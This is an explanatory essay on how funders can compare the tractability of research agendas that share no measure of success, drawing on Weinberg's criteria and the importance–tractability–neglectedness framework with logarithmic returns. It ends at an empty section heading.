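# Judging the tractability of research agendas that share no measure of success

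## What tractability means when goals differ

Governments, foundations and universities fund research in many fields and rarely have enough money for all of it, so they have to choose between research agendas. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that people pursue over years towards a stated goal. The choice is fairly easy when the agendas have a shared success metric, meaning one measure of progress that supporters of every agenda accept. For example, two teams working on cheaper solar panels can compare cost per watt. An oceanographer and a particle physicist have no such measure in common, though both may draw on the same budget.

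The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Criteria for scientific choice* (1964, first published in 1963). *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* (Bromley, 2003) puts the growth of US federal spending on science in the mid-1960s at roughly 20% a year. That growth ended abruptly before the decade was out. Weinberg had foreseen such a limit, and that society would then have to choose among "different, often incommensurable, fields of science".

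Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend over five years, and three groups want it. Neuroscientists want to build an instrument that records the activity of every neuron in a worm. Mathematicians want to prove a theorem guaranteeing how trained neural networks behave. (Neural networks are the software behind current AI systems, and they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.) People have tried and failed for 20 years to prove such a theorem. The third group wants to write tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Each group tells the funder that its problem is tractable.

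### Three questions in one word

People who call a research agenda "tractable" may mean different things. They may mean that the group can reach its goal, that more money would help, or that the goal is worth reaching.

Feasibility is the probability that a project reaches a stated goal by a stated date with stated resources. Tractability, in the strict sense, is how much progress a given increase in resources would bring. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. (A common formula multiplies importance and tractability by neglectedness, which is how few resources the problem already gets.)

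Feasibility and tractability are the two terms people most often confuse. Feasibility is p(R), the probability of reaching the goal by the date on a budget of R. If we count progress as probability of success, the project's tractability for an extra sum r is p(R + r) − p(R). Suppose another million dollars would raise one project's chance of success from 90% to 91% and a second project's from 5% to 15%. The first project is far more feasible, but the second is ten times as tractable. Counting progress as probability is a simplification, since a group that misses its goal can still produce useful partial results.

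Weinberg applied his criteria to five fields, and his verdicts show that the three questions can have different answers in practice. On nuclear energy, he claimed that with a tenth of the effort then going into manned space flight, engineers could within ten or fifteen years develop reactors that would tap the energy in the earth's residual uranium and thorium. This is a proper feasibility claim, with a goal, a date and a level of resources. Nobody could check it without the date and the resources.

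Alvin Weinberg gave molecular biology his highest grades and wanted it to have as much public support as possible. But he thought money was not what limited its growth, so he asked for more postgraduate students and research fellows. His reasoning shows that a field's tractability depends on which resource is added. A dollar spent on trained people might have done a great deal in a field where a dollar spent on equipment did little.

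The behavioural sciences were the opposite case. Weinberg considered them relevant to every aspect of human existence and thought their researchers were good, but he doubted that they saw clearly how to attack their most important problems. He thought their small budgets were right for the time being. He was describing a field with high importance and low tractability. Many arguments about funding go wrong because one person is talking about importance and the other about tractability. In the invented case, a sceptic may point to 20 years of failure at the theorem, and a supporter may answer that the theorem would be enormously valuable. Both can be right, so they have not yet disagreed.

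### How a common measure goes missing

If every agenda had the same kind of goal, the funder could at least estimate feasibility and tractability for each and compare the numbers. This may not work for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the goals differ. In an essay on biomedical research in the National Institutes of Health anthology *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, Weinberg compared particle physics with medicine. Physicists were finding beautiful mathematical symmetries among subatomic particles, while medical researchers hoped to cure leukaemia. Weinberg thought the symmetries were magnificent for anyone able to understand them, but that the cure was more urgent. Someone could disagree, and knowing more about how either field was progressing would not settle the dispute, because it concerns what the public should want.

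Other agendas share a goal but measure progress in different units. Medical research and medical practice both aim to reduce disease, but a hospital can count the patients it treats this year, whereas a laboratory counts the mechanisms it has understood, and any benefit to patients comes later. Weinberg argued that biomedical research should compete for money mainly with medical practice, since both serve the same end. He believed they were already competing for people. The share of first-year US medical students with A grades had fallen from 40% to 13.4% between 1950 and 1960, and he attributed part of the decline to government fellowships that went to research students but rarely to medical students, though he admitted that this was hard to document.

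Different units are a milder problem than different goals. In principle, one could convert laboratory findings into years of healthy life and compare them with what a clinic achieves. The conversion requires a forecast, which would probably be bad, but it is possible because the laboratory and the clinic both aim to improve health.

Units of progress can differ within pure science too. The particle physicist Steven Weinberg (1998) wrote that his colleagues hope to find a final theory and so end their own line of work, while most other scientists look forward to an endless supply of interesting problems. A physicist with that hope would measure progress by how much work remains before the final theory. Someone who studies turbulence or consciousness may have no such endpoint to measure against.

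Tractability is hardest to judge when specialists dispute what counts as progress within a single agenda. In the 1950s physicists discovered that the laws of physics do not always apply equally to a process and its mirror image. Alvin Weinberg named this as one of the few results of high-energy physics that mattered much to the rest of science. Victor Weisskopf, then director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, agreed that the result mattered but disagreed about why. In *Two Open Letters*, their exchange on the subject, he pointed out that the discovery had hardly any practical use in other disciplines, apart from some help in working out the properties of nuclear energy levels. He thought it mattered because it changed how physicists thought about symmetry. The two agreed that the discovery was a great one but would look for different things in the next one,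 so a longer list of discoveries would not settle their disagreement.

Rustum Roy (1984), in *Alternatives to Review by Peers*, thought the problem was general. He wrote that science has no definition of the "best science", and that a civil engineer and a theoretical physicist value such different things that any group of reviewers tends to reinforce its own ruling ideas.

The invented funder faces all of this at once. The worm instrument and the AI tests have different goals. The theorem and the tests arguably share the goal of safer AI, but a proof and a list of detected abilities are different kinds of result. The people who write tests can also disagree among themselves about what a result means. When a system fails to do something dangerous, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have known how to draw it out.

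### Weinberg's criteria

Weinberg replaced the missing measure with a list of questions. He divided them into internal criteria, which a field's members can judge, and external criteria, which they cannot. The two internal criteria are whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent.

The external criteria concern why anyone should pursue one field rather than another. Technological merit is a field's relevance to a technology that society has decided it wants. Scientific merit is how much the field contributes to neighbouring fields. In a phrase that Bromley quotes, the best field is the one that "illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines". Social merit is the field's relevance to human welfare and values, in which Weinberg included national prestige and international cooperation. He gave the external criteria more weight than the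 internal ones.

Weinberg's internal criteria mostly bear on feasibility and tractability, and his external criteria on importance. Ripeness is the closest match to tractability. Weinberg held that a field should get very large-scale support only once such support was likely to produce useful results, which is very nearly the strict definition of tractability.

Weinberg gave a philosophical reason and a practical one why a field's members can't settle the external questions themselves. The philosophical reason, which he called a venerable principle, is that one must judge the value of any "universe of discourse" from outside it. Physicists can establish that a result is correct, and deep by the standards of physics, but they can't use physics to determine how much physics a country ought to fund.

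The practical reason came from reading what scientific fields wrote about themselves. During the 1960s the US National Academy of Sciences sponsored reports on the achievements and needs of individual disciplines. Weinberg complained, in the essay reprinted in the National Institutes of Health anthology, that every report described outstanding achievements, superb promise and very expensive needs. He didn't blame the people who wrote them, since each field was supposed to make the best case for itself. Bromley had the same experience decades later. As a working physicist he enjoyed such surveys, but in the White House he found them less useful than he had hoped, because enthusiasts had written them and made everything sound worth more money.

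The philosophical reason holds even when the practical one doesn't. A funder can correct for enthusiasm by discounting what everybody says or by asking people with less at stake. But even perfectly candid physicists would have no special authority on whether the public should prefer a new particle to a new hospital. The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes a related point about science as a whole. He argues that judging research only by the significant truths it collects means accepting a "myth of purity", and would allow morally suspect projects.

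However, outsiders can't do the job alone either. In Weinberg's scheme, whether particle physics will help chemistry is an external question, but it's also a question of fact, and particle physicists and chemists know far more about it than anyone else. Roy concluded that reviewers should therefore include people from neighbouring fields. By his account, no US government agency explicitly did this in 1984. Reviewers came from the applicant's own narrow speciality, so someone who worked with one kind of plasma would not review a proposal about another.

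Weinberg also proposed a way to make the problem smaller. He argued that applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same practical end, as medical research does with hospitals, rather than with science in general. Basic research close to some application should be an overhead charge on that application, so that the budget for biology would rise and fall with the budget for medicine. The purest basic research should be an overhead charge on the country's whole technical effort, with politicians setting the percentage. This leaves smaller choices, each within an allocation that has its own purpose. He thought these choices would still need criteria, because every allocation would have more claimants than money. Setting the percentage for the purest research also still requires a judgment about importance.

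### Agreeing on the criteria and not on the grades

Weisskopf's letter is the most instructive objection to Weinberg's scheme because he accepted so much of it. He adopted all three external criteria and even Weinberg's definition of scientific merit, and he agreed that high-energy physics had little technological merit for the moment. But he rated the field's scientific merit high, while Weinberg had rated it low.

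Weinberg argued that the subnuclear world was "remote" from the rest of physical science. Weisskopf replied that protons and neutrons make up all ordinary matter, so the question of what is inside them could not be less remote. He conceded that most chemists could ignore the inside of the nucleus, but said that most scientists could also ignore relativity, and nobody regretted its development. He also saw a more direct connection to astronomy. Astronomers had just found violent events at the centres of galaxies that released far more energy than ordinary nuclear processes could explain, and he thought subnuclear particles probably had a part in them.

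Weinberg explained that he had used the word to mean that few other sciences needed results from high-energy physics to go on. In 1926, he said, the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, and quantum mechanics then let many fields move faster. He could not imagine high-energy physics doing the same. Relativity had been cheap, and he did not object to cheap discoveries.

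Weisskopf and Weinberg therefore disagree mainly about what it means for one field to illuminate another. For Weisskopf, a field does this by changing the deepest ideas that other fields rest on, even if no one in those fields immediately works differently. Weinberg wanted it to help other fields solve problems that were holding them up. His reading is easier to check, since one can ask chemists what results they are waiting for, and that seems a real advantage for someone who has to spend money this year. But it also excludes by definition most of what Weisskopf cared about. Both men were insiders. Weisskopf ran the leading European laboratory for the field he was defending, and Weinberg, who ran a nuclear laboratory, had rated nuclear energy highly.

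The criteria had mixed success afterwards. Bromley chaired a national survey of physics, with Weinberg on the committee. The survey revised the criteria and in 1972 published priorities for some 69 parts of the subject. Two hundred physicists took part, and Bromley never claimed that the list was a consensus. Astronomers, who were fewer, did better. They could agree on a ranking, and over about 40 years the government funded their projects roughly in that order. But they then became reluctant to change the order, which left little room for surprises such as the discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Hardly anyone tried to set priorities across whole fields. In 1977 Roy suggested that the National Academy of Sciences consider dividing the science budget without regard to past shares. Its president told him that the task was impossible because it would set scientists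 bitterly against one another.

Bromley still believed that a funder could get a first approximation with arithmetic. He proposed six questions about any piece of research, including how much fundamental new understanding it might provide and how much it would contribute to national security, competitiveness or the quality of life. Judges score each answer from 1 to 10 and add up the scores, weighting them if they have agreed on weights in advance.

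Two imaginary agendas are scored on understanding and public benefit. Agenda A scores 9 for understanding and 3 for public benefit, and Agenda B scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, both get 12. If understanding counts double, A wins by 21 to 16, and if public benefit counts double, B wins by 20 to 15. Even if the scores are accurate, the ranking depends entirely on the weights, that is, on how much understanding is worth how much public benefit. The sum is a shared measure of success only if the supporters of both agendas accept the weights.

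### Incommensurable and still comparable

It may be possible to compare a theorem with a worm even without a common scale for measuring them. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines two things as incommensurable if there is no cardinal scale, like kilograms, for measuring how much more value one has than the other. They are incomparable only if no positive value relation holds between them, meaning a relation like "better than" that describes how they do compare. Incomparability is the much stronger claim, because people can rank things without having a unit for them. For example, they can say that one friend is kinder than another without being able to say by how many points.

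So a funder can still make some comparisons with confidence, even without a common unit for measuring success. For example, a promising plan for the worm instrument is a better use of money than a plan to prove the theorem by a method that someone has already shown cannot work.

Comparisons also have to be made in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes value comparison as usually a relation between three things: A, B, and the value by which they are compared. Weinberg made good use of this point in arguing against manned space flight. If the purpose was prestige, he wrote, the government should ask whether a man on the moon would bring more of it than solving the waterlogging of the Indus valley in Pakistan. Moon landings and drainage seem impossible to compare until someone names the value, and then there is at least a question one can try to answer.

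In the remaining cases, a funder has named the value, looked hard at both options, and still can't call either one better. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, holds that such options can be comparable without being equally good, contrary to the usual assumption. They may be "on a par", her term for a fourth way two things can compare, besides better, worse and equal. Her example is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

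The argument against equality starts with what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes as two very different items, each better in some respects and neither better overall. If the careers in accounting and skydiving were exactly equal, a small raise for the accountant would make accounting the better career. But it doesn't seem to. Someone torn between the two is still torn after the raise, so the careers were not equal.

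The two could still be incomparable, so Chang needs another argument to rule that out. Applied to the invented case, it goes roughly like this. A dreadful version of the worm instrument is clearly worse than the AI tests, and therefore comparable with them. If it is improved very slightly in one respect, surely so small a change can't make the two incomparable. After enough of these small improvements, the instrument is excellent, and it must still be comparable with the tests. If it is also neither better nor worse than the tests, nor equal to them, then some fourth relation must hold.

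Luke Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument is the old puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague, as "heap" is, the chain of small steps proves nothing. If it is precise, Elson argues, the argument either assumes its conclusion or won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Chang had anticipated the worry and argued that the word isn't vague. Elson's objection looks strong, and at the least it means that parity is contested.

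A funder does not need to settle whether parity exists. Either way, the clear cases show that options can be compared without a common unit. The argument from small improvements still counts against treating every hard case as a tie. Even someone who thinks it is merely vague which option is better should not expect a trivial advantage to decide the matter.

The theories disagree about what reason can do in the hard cases that remain. Martijn Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, contrasts Chang with the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz regards options of this sort as incomparable and concludes that reason cannot guide the choice between them. Chang holds that they are often on a par and that a choice between them can still be rationally justified. A funder who sides with Raz can pick the worm instrument over the tests without further explanation. One who sides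 with Chang would not let a 1% discount on the instrument settle the choice, but would still owe the people who wrote the tests a reason for it.

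## A first comparison by importance, tractability and neglectedness

A funder with three hundred proposals can't study each one closely, so it needs a rough way to decide which deserve a closer look. One popular method in philanthropy is to rate each problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness and multiply the ratings. Bromley proposed a similar method but added up grades, and a sum of grades is not an amount of anything. If the three factors here are defined carefully, their product is the good that an extra dollar would do.

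### From three questions to a formula

In 2012 GiveWell Labs, the experimental branch of GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, was deciding which kinds of giving to investigate. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012) that no established philanthropist seemed to list all the causes one might work on and then choose by potential impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing. Of 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation and one on biological threats.

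A year later, Karnofsky (2013) added tractability to the list in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, which looked for causes that got unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. A "cause" meant a set of problems whose specialists tend to deal with one another and need overlapping knowledge, so it is somewhat broader than a research agenda. A first look at a cause took about 20 hours and covered what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it.

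By that September, GiveWell (2013) had published ten of these quick studies and compiled a list of candidates. Research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter warming) was on the list because it got so little money compared with other responses to climate change. Criminal justice reform was on the list partly because an adviser thought US states might change their policies within a few years.

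GiveWell's ratings were rough. Karnofsky wrote in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* that his team could judge all three factors only at "fairly low resolution". On tractability, they could recognise a cause for which the time seemed right and a crowded cause stuck in stalemate, and they put everything else in one large middle group. He therefore favoured causes that clearly stood out on one factor and did at least as well on the other two as their closest rivals, which seems a sensible way to use such coarse ratings.

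The quantitative version came from Owen Cotton-Barratt at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, gave each factor a mathematical meaning, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours built its own method on the work. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, lists the definitions:

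- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving 1% of some disease would save 500 years of healthy life, that 1% more money would solve 0.1% of it, and that the field has $2 million. An extra 1% is $20,000, which buys 50 years of healthy life, or one year for every $400.

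Tractability here means how much more of a problem would be solved if resources grew by a given percentage. Earlier it meant how much progress a fixed sum would buy, which in this scheme is tractability multiplied by neglectedness. The difference matters because doubling the funding of a $1 billion field might solve more of its problem than doubling that of a $1 million field, but a funder with $1 million can double only the smaller field's funding.

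The formula needs the shared measure of success that the agendas lack, because "good done" has to be in the same unit for every problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses a table of exchange rates. The table gives the same score to cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1%, adding $10 trillion a year to world output and saving 100 million years of healthy life a year. 80,000 Hours calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to value judgements. A funder who rejects the exchange rates can still use the other two factors, tractability and neglectedness.

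### Logarithmic returns

Let S(R) be the share of a problem that a field has solved with total resources R, and let V be the value of solving all of it. The next dollar then brings V × S′(R), where S′(R) is the extra share solved per extra dollar. Multiplying and dividing by R gives

V × S′(R) = V × [R × S′(R)] × [1/R].

The three terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The equation holds for any field, so it yields no predictions by itself. It does if we assume that tractability stays the same as a field grows. Then R × S′(R) equals a constant k, so S′(R) = k/R, and S(R) is logarithmic, equal to k ln(R) plus a constant. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) credits the assumption to a talk by Cotton-Barratt.

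Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If a funder adds $1 million to a field that has $1 million, the logarithm of the field's resources, ln(R), rises by ln(2), or 0.69. In a field with $100 million, the same gift raises ln(R) by ln(1.01), or about 0.01. If the two fields are equally important and equally tractable, the gift does about 70 times as much good in the small one. The ratio for the first dollar is 100, but it falls to about 70 for the whole gift because the gift makes the small field noticeably less neglected.

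*Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), from the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research money. If we make two large assumptions, that deaths measure importance and that doubling research funding would solve the same share of either disease, an extra research dollar does about 12 times as much good on tuberculosis as on cancer.

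Returns should diminish because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt also argues that they should diminish logarithmically. The argument assumes a field with many problems whose costs are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that as many cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. It also assumes that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest problems will then spend ten times as much on each band as on the one before, for about the same benefit, so total benefit grows with the logarithm of spending.

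The result still holds under some changes in how researchers choose problems. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, whose researchers worked on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort would achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the model it achieved about a quarter as much. The approximation is worse near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the rest. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) reports supporting data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress.

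Anyone who applies the formula to research also has to decide which resources to count. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so only spending within that period counts. Because a vaccine is a one-off solution, everything ever spent looking for it counts. By that rule, the theorem about neural networks is less neglected than it looks from its current budget, because people have been trying to prove it for 20 years.

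### Problems of unknown difficulty

Suppose an agenda depends on one experiment that costs $50 million, and nothing smaller would help. The first $49 million achieves nothing without the last million, but the logarithmic formula gives the earliest money the highest value. The actual value of a $1 million gift depends on whether other people will pay the remaining $49 million.

A funder who knows what solving a problem would cost can draw up a budget without the formula. In research, though, often nobody knows the cost. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case in an essay from July 2014. In the model, a problem has a difficulty D, the amount that must be spent to solve it. Spending less achieves nothing. The funder is so unsure of D that they wouldn't place it in any tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, with more than 30% confidence.

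A simple way to represent such a belief is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest plausible difficulty y. Then

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

This is again a logarithmic curve. Progress on any single problem jumps at some level of funding, but the funder doesn't know that level, and averaging over the possible levels gives a smooth curve. So the $50 million experiment is an objection to the formula only if someone knows the $50 million figure.

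Failure so far is also evidence, because if a field has spent z without success, D must be greater than z. The chance that the next dollar succeeds then becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). If the plausible range runs from $1 million to $10 billion, each tenfold step gets a 25% chance. Another $1 million then has a 7.5% chance of success in a field that has spent $1 million without success, and a 0.2% chance in one that has spent $100 million.

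These figures assume that a solution exists somewhere in the range. Cotton-Barratt's December essay drops that assumption and adds p, the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. Suppose a funder starts with a 50% chance that the theorem can be proved for between $1 million and $10 billion. If mathematicians spend $100 million and fail, they have covered half the range on a logarithmic scale, and the funder should lower that chance to one in three. Twenty years of failure should therefore reduce the funder's estimate, but it is far from conclusive by itself.

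The same essay also arrives at the three factors by comparing spending a dollar on research now with saving it for a year. Spending it now raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k = p ÷ ln(y/z). If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the expected benefit of spending the dollar now is kB/z. Here B is the importance of the problem, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework, and took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust.

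Other funders are active in nuclear fusion, so for this example Cotton-Barratt assumed that spending grows steadily and divided by annual spending instead of the total to date. The inputs were spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22 of benefit for every dollar spent.

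If the effort needed is 10,000 times what the world has spent, rather than 100 times, the answer falls only to $11, because the formula uses the logarithm of that ratio. If p is 1% rather than 50%, the answer falls to 43 cents. The result therefore depends much more on whether anyone can solve the problem at all than on how much more work it needs. A funder has to estimate p from other evidence, such as the record of similar programmes.

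The model can also mislead a funder who knows a little about the problem. A known, unavoidable expense sets a minimum for D. A slow method that is sure to work sets a maximum, and much of the probability should then lie just below it. A solution may also be possible but clearly far off, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of sending people to other stars. For this case, the essay adds a separate factor that can reduce tractability to almost nothing.

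### How much tractability can vary

Since the remaining effort enters only through its logarithm, tractability should vary less than importance or neglectedness. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) applies this to discussions of priorities. One person says that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, and another answers that B might be 100 times more tractable. Kwa argues from four premises that this answer is a much bolder claim than it sounds.

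- Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves the same expected share of a problem.
- For a typical problem, that share is 10%.
- A problem ten times *less* tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, before anyone could expect to solve 10% of it. Most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, Kwa thinks, humanity would have much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.
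- A problem ten times *more* tractable would disappear after one doubling. People rarely find one like that which is also large and neglected.

Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical one, and the whole range is 100-fold. The 80,000 Hours scoring table allows a 10,000-fold range.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about hard problems. If returns are logarithmic and each doubling of resources solves only 0.1% of a problem, solving 10% would take 100 doublings, which multiplies the resources by about 10³⁰. Calling a problem 100 times less tractable than usual therefore amounts to saying that nobody will ever solve it.

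Kwa's exceptions matter most for research. Some problems don't have logarithmic returns. Clearing a yard full of rubbish, for example, takes about the same effort per load from start to finish. Other problems may be unsolvable in theory, or nobody may have a plan of attack, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation. The invented theorem could fall under either of these last two exceptions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is provable, and that if it is, doubling the resources would give a 10% chance of success. The expected gain from doubling is then 0.5%, one-twentieth of the gain for Kwa's typical problem. If the chance that it is provable is 0.1%, the gain is one-thousandth, and Kwa's argument sets no lower limit on that chance.

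So reviewers can't rely on the 100-fold range for an agenda that may be impossible, but it can still help them diagnose a disagreement. If two reviewers' estimates of tractability differ by a factor of 1,000, they probably disagree about whether the goal is possible, or whether anyone knows how to start, and they would do better to argue about that directly.

Readers of Kwa's post tested it on the case of a student who has spent 100 hours on a hard mathematics problem without making progress. One reader thought the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was above 1%, barring strong evidence that the problem was exceptionally hard. Another thought a figure below 1% was reasonable if the student had tried everything they knew and could learn nothing new. Similarly, for the theorem, a grant to repeat old methods is much less likely to succeed than one that brings in new methods,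 even if both double the budget.

Cotton-Barratt, replying to Kwa, called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting belief for someone who knows nothing about the problem's structure. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people knew more than that. Doubling vaccine funding from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have helped much, because neither sum could pay for getting doses to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

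Coefficient Giving also puts less weight on tractability than it once did, but for a different reason. It has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites its early support for the movement to allow more house-building, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. A single success chosen by the funder is weak evidence. Tractability may also vary enormously even if it is hard to predict, so the funder's experience doesn't support Kwa's conclusion, though both lead a funder to rely more on importance.

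### Objections to the framework

Critics have objected most to neglectedness, partly because people can count it twice. Suppose a reviewer marks down a $100 million field as intractable because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The funder then divides by $100 million, penalising the field again for the same reason. 80,000 Hours admits that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting. The exact definitions avoid it if reviewers estimate how much of the remaining problem a doubling of resources would solve, but this is hard in practice. Karnofsky found that he could not judge tractability without thinking about crowdedness, because a gap in existing efforts was one reason to hope that a newcomer would make a difference.

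Critics also say the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Dividing by R is right only if returns are logarithmic. If they are constant, as with the rubbish, it doesn't matter how much others have spent. If they are increasing, a crowded field may be the better choice, and 80,000 Hours accepts that this can happen in fields with fewer than about 100 people. According to the EA Forum, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version that replaces neglectedness with "leverage". Leverage describes how existing work changes the value of further work, and it allows for constant or increasing returns.

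Neglect can also be a warning, because other funders may have looked at the problem and found no way to make progress on it. One of Kwa's readers had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause and gave up on it because there were no organisations to fund. 80,000 Hours replies that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people it affects. That seems right, but it means the funder has to find out why a field is small, which they can't learn from spending figures.

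A more basic objection is that the framework is redundant. Anyone who knew all three factors could work out the good done per dollar directly, without the quantities that cancel. Defenders answer that people can guess the parts more easily than the whole. Few specialists could say how much good $1,000 would do for AI safety, but many would offer an opinion on what would happen if the field doubled. Critics reply that even this opinion requires some idea of the total effort needed. If a group can describe what it would do with the money and what would follow, a direct estimate is better, and the three factors only add sources of error. When nobody can describe that, the framework at least produces a rough number whose parts people can dispute.

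Some critics accept the framework for causes but not for projects. Karnofsky deliberately chose causes over projects because his team's opinions of individual projects changed drastically until it understood the surrounding field and its other funders. But a grant pays for a project, which can be much better or worse than the average of its field. Research agendas are an awkward case because each has a method as well as a goal. Even unlimited money for the theorem might make AI only partly safer, since people can misuse a system that behaves exactly as the theorem guarantees. The funder should therefore count only the part of the problem that the method could ever solve.

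The most damaging mistake in practice is to define the problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting its resources. Suppose that making AI safe is worth 100 units of good and that the world has spent $1 billion on it. Tests for one dangerous ability are worth 2 units and have received $10 million. Dividing importance by spending gives 0.1 units per million dollars for the whole problem and 0.2 for the tests. Someone who credits the tests with all 100 units but counts only the $10 million gets 10, which is 50 times too high.

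80,000 Hours therefore tells its readers to assess importance and neglectedness together. This can be hard because useful work may go on under another name. For example, few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, but much biomedical research probably contributes to understanding them. 80,000 Hours counts only the direct effort and lowers the tractability score to compensate. Defining a cause narrowly can also be legitimate. Many foundations worked on criminal justice when GiveWell looked at it, but few were pursuing the ideas that interested GiveWell's staff. The staff treated those ideas as an uncrowded cause.

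Researchers can exploit Kwa's range if their agenda's boundaries are loosely defined. Suppose they add to its mission a neighbouring problem that is 1,000 times as important, that nobody funds and that nobody knows how to solve. The agenda's importance rises 1,000-fold and its total funding hardly changes. A funder who assumes that tractability has fallen by at most 100-fold will now rate the agenda ten times higher, even though the researchers will do the same work as before.

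### Making a first sift

A funder can avoid most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order and leaving importance until last.

1. Write down each agenda's goal, and what lies outside it, in a few sentences. Use the same boundary at every later step.
2. Estimate the total that everyone has spent on that goal so far, including people who don't use the agenda's name. The right power of ten will do for a start.
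3. Ask what share of the goal a doubling of that total would achieve or, if the goal is all or nothing, what chance of success it would add. Ask separately whether the goal may be impossible, and reduce the answer accordingly.
4. Work out what the funder's own money would buy. If a doubling achieves a share d, then adding r to a total of R achieves about d × log₂(1 + r/R).
5. Calculate how many times more valuable one goal would have to be than another to reverse the order, and put that question to whoever is entitled to decide it.

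With invented figures, and $10 million to spend, the three agendas might look like this.

| Agenda | Spent so far | Achieved by a doubling | Achieved by an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm instrument | $40 million | 20% | 6.4% |
| Theorem | $10 million | 2% | 2.0% |
| AI tests | $100 million | 20% | 2.8% |

The theorem beats the instrument only if proving it would be worth more than 3.2 times as much as building the instrument. For the tests the figure is 2.3. The funder still has to judge how much these different results are worth relative to each other, but the question is now much more definite. Cotton-Barratt thought the model's simplifications would usually make its answers wrong by a factor of no more than two or three, and errors in the inputs add to that, so a gap of this size is no reason to reject an agenda. It would be reasonable to drop an agenda at this stage if it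 were behind by a factor of ten or more on any values the funder takes seriously.

Some signs should make a funder distrust the result:

- **Somebody can name the price.** If engineers know that the worm instrument will cost $50 million in total, the last $10 million completes it, and the 6.4% in the table is absurd. If they know that it will cost $80 million, the same $10 million buys nothing unless someone else pays the remaining $30 million.
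- **The order changes when someone redraws a boundary**, although no researcher would do anything differently.
- **An agenda wins only because its field is tiny.** As spending approaches zero, the formula's estimate of the next dollar's value rises without limit. 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.
- **Nobody can say who would receive the money** or what they would do first.
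- **The factors depend on each other.** Suppose the theorem will turn out, with equal probability, to be either a weak result worth 1 unit that mathematicians have a 90% chance of proving, or a strong one worth 1,000 units with a 0.1% chance. The average value is about 500 and the average chance about 45%, which multiply to 225. The true expected value is 0.95, because the theorem is valuable only in the case where it is almost impossible to prove.

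## Estimating the chance of success from past programmes

After the first sift, the funder has only weak guesses about how far extra effort would raise each agenda's chance of success and whether its goal is possible at all. Evidence from past programmes can improve both guesses. The funder picks a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and finds its base rate, the frequency of success in that class. If 30 of 100 comparable projects reached their goals within five years, 30% is a sensible starting probability for the next one. The funder can then adjust that figure for whatever is unusual about the case.

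The arithmetic is trivial once someone has a list of the 100 projects. For most kinds of research nobody does.

### Counting the failures

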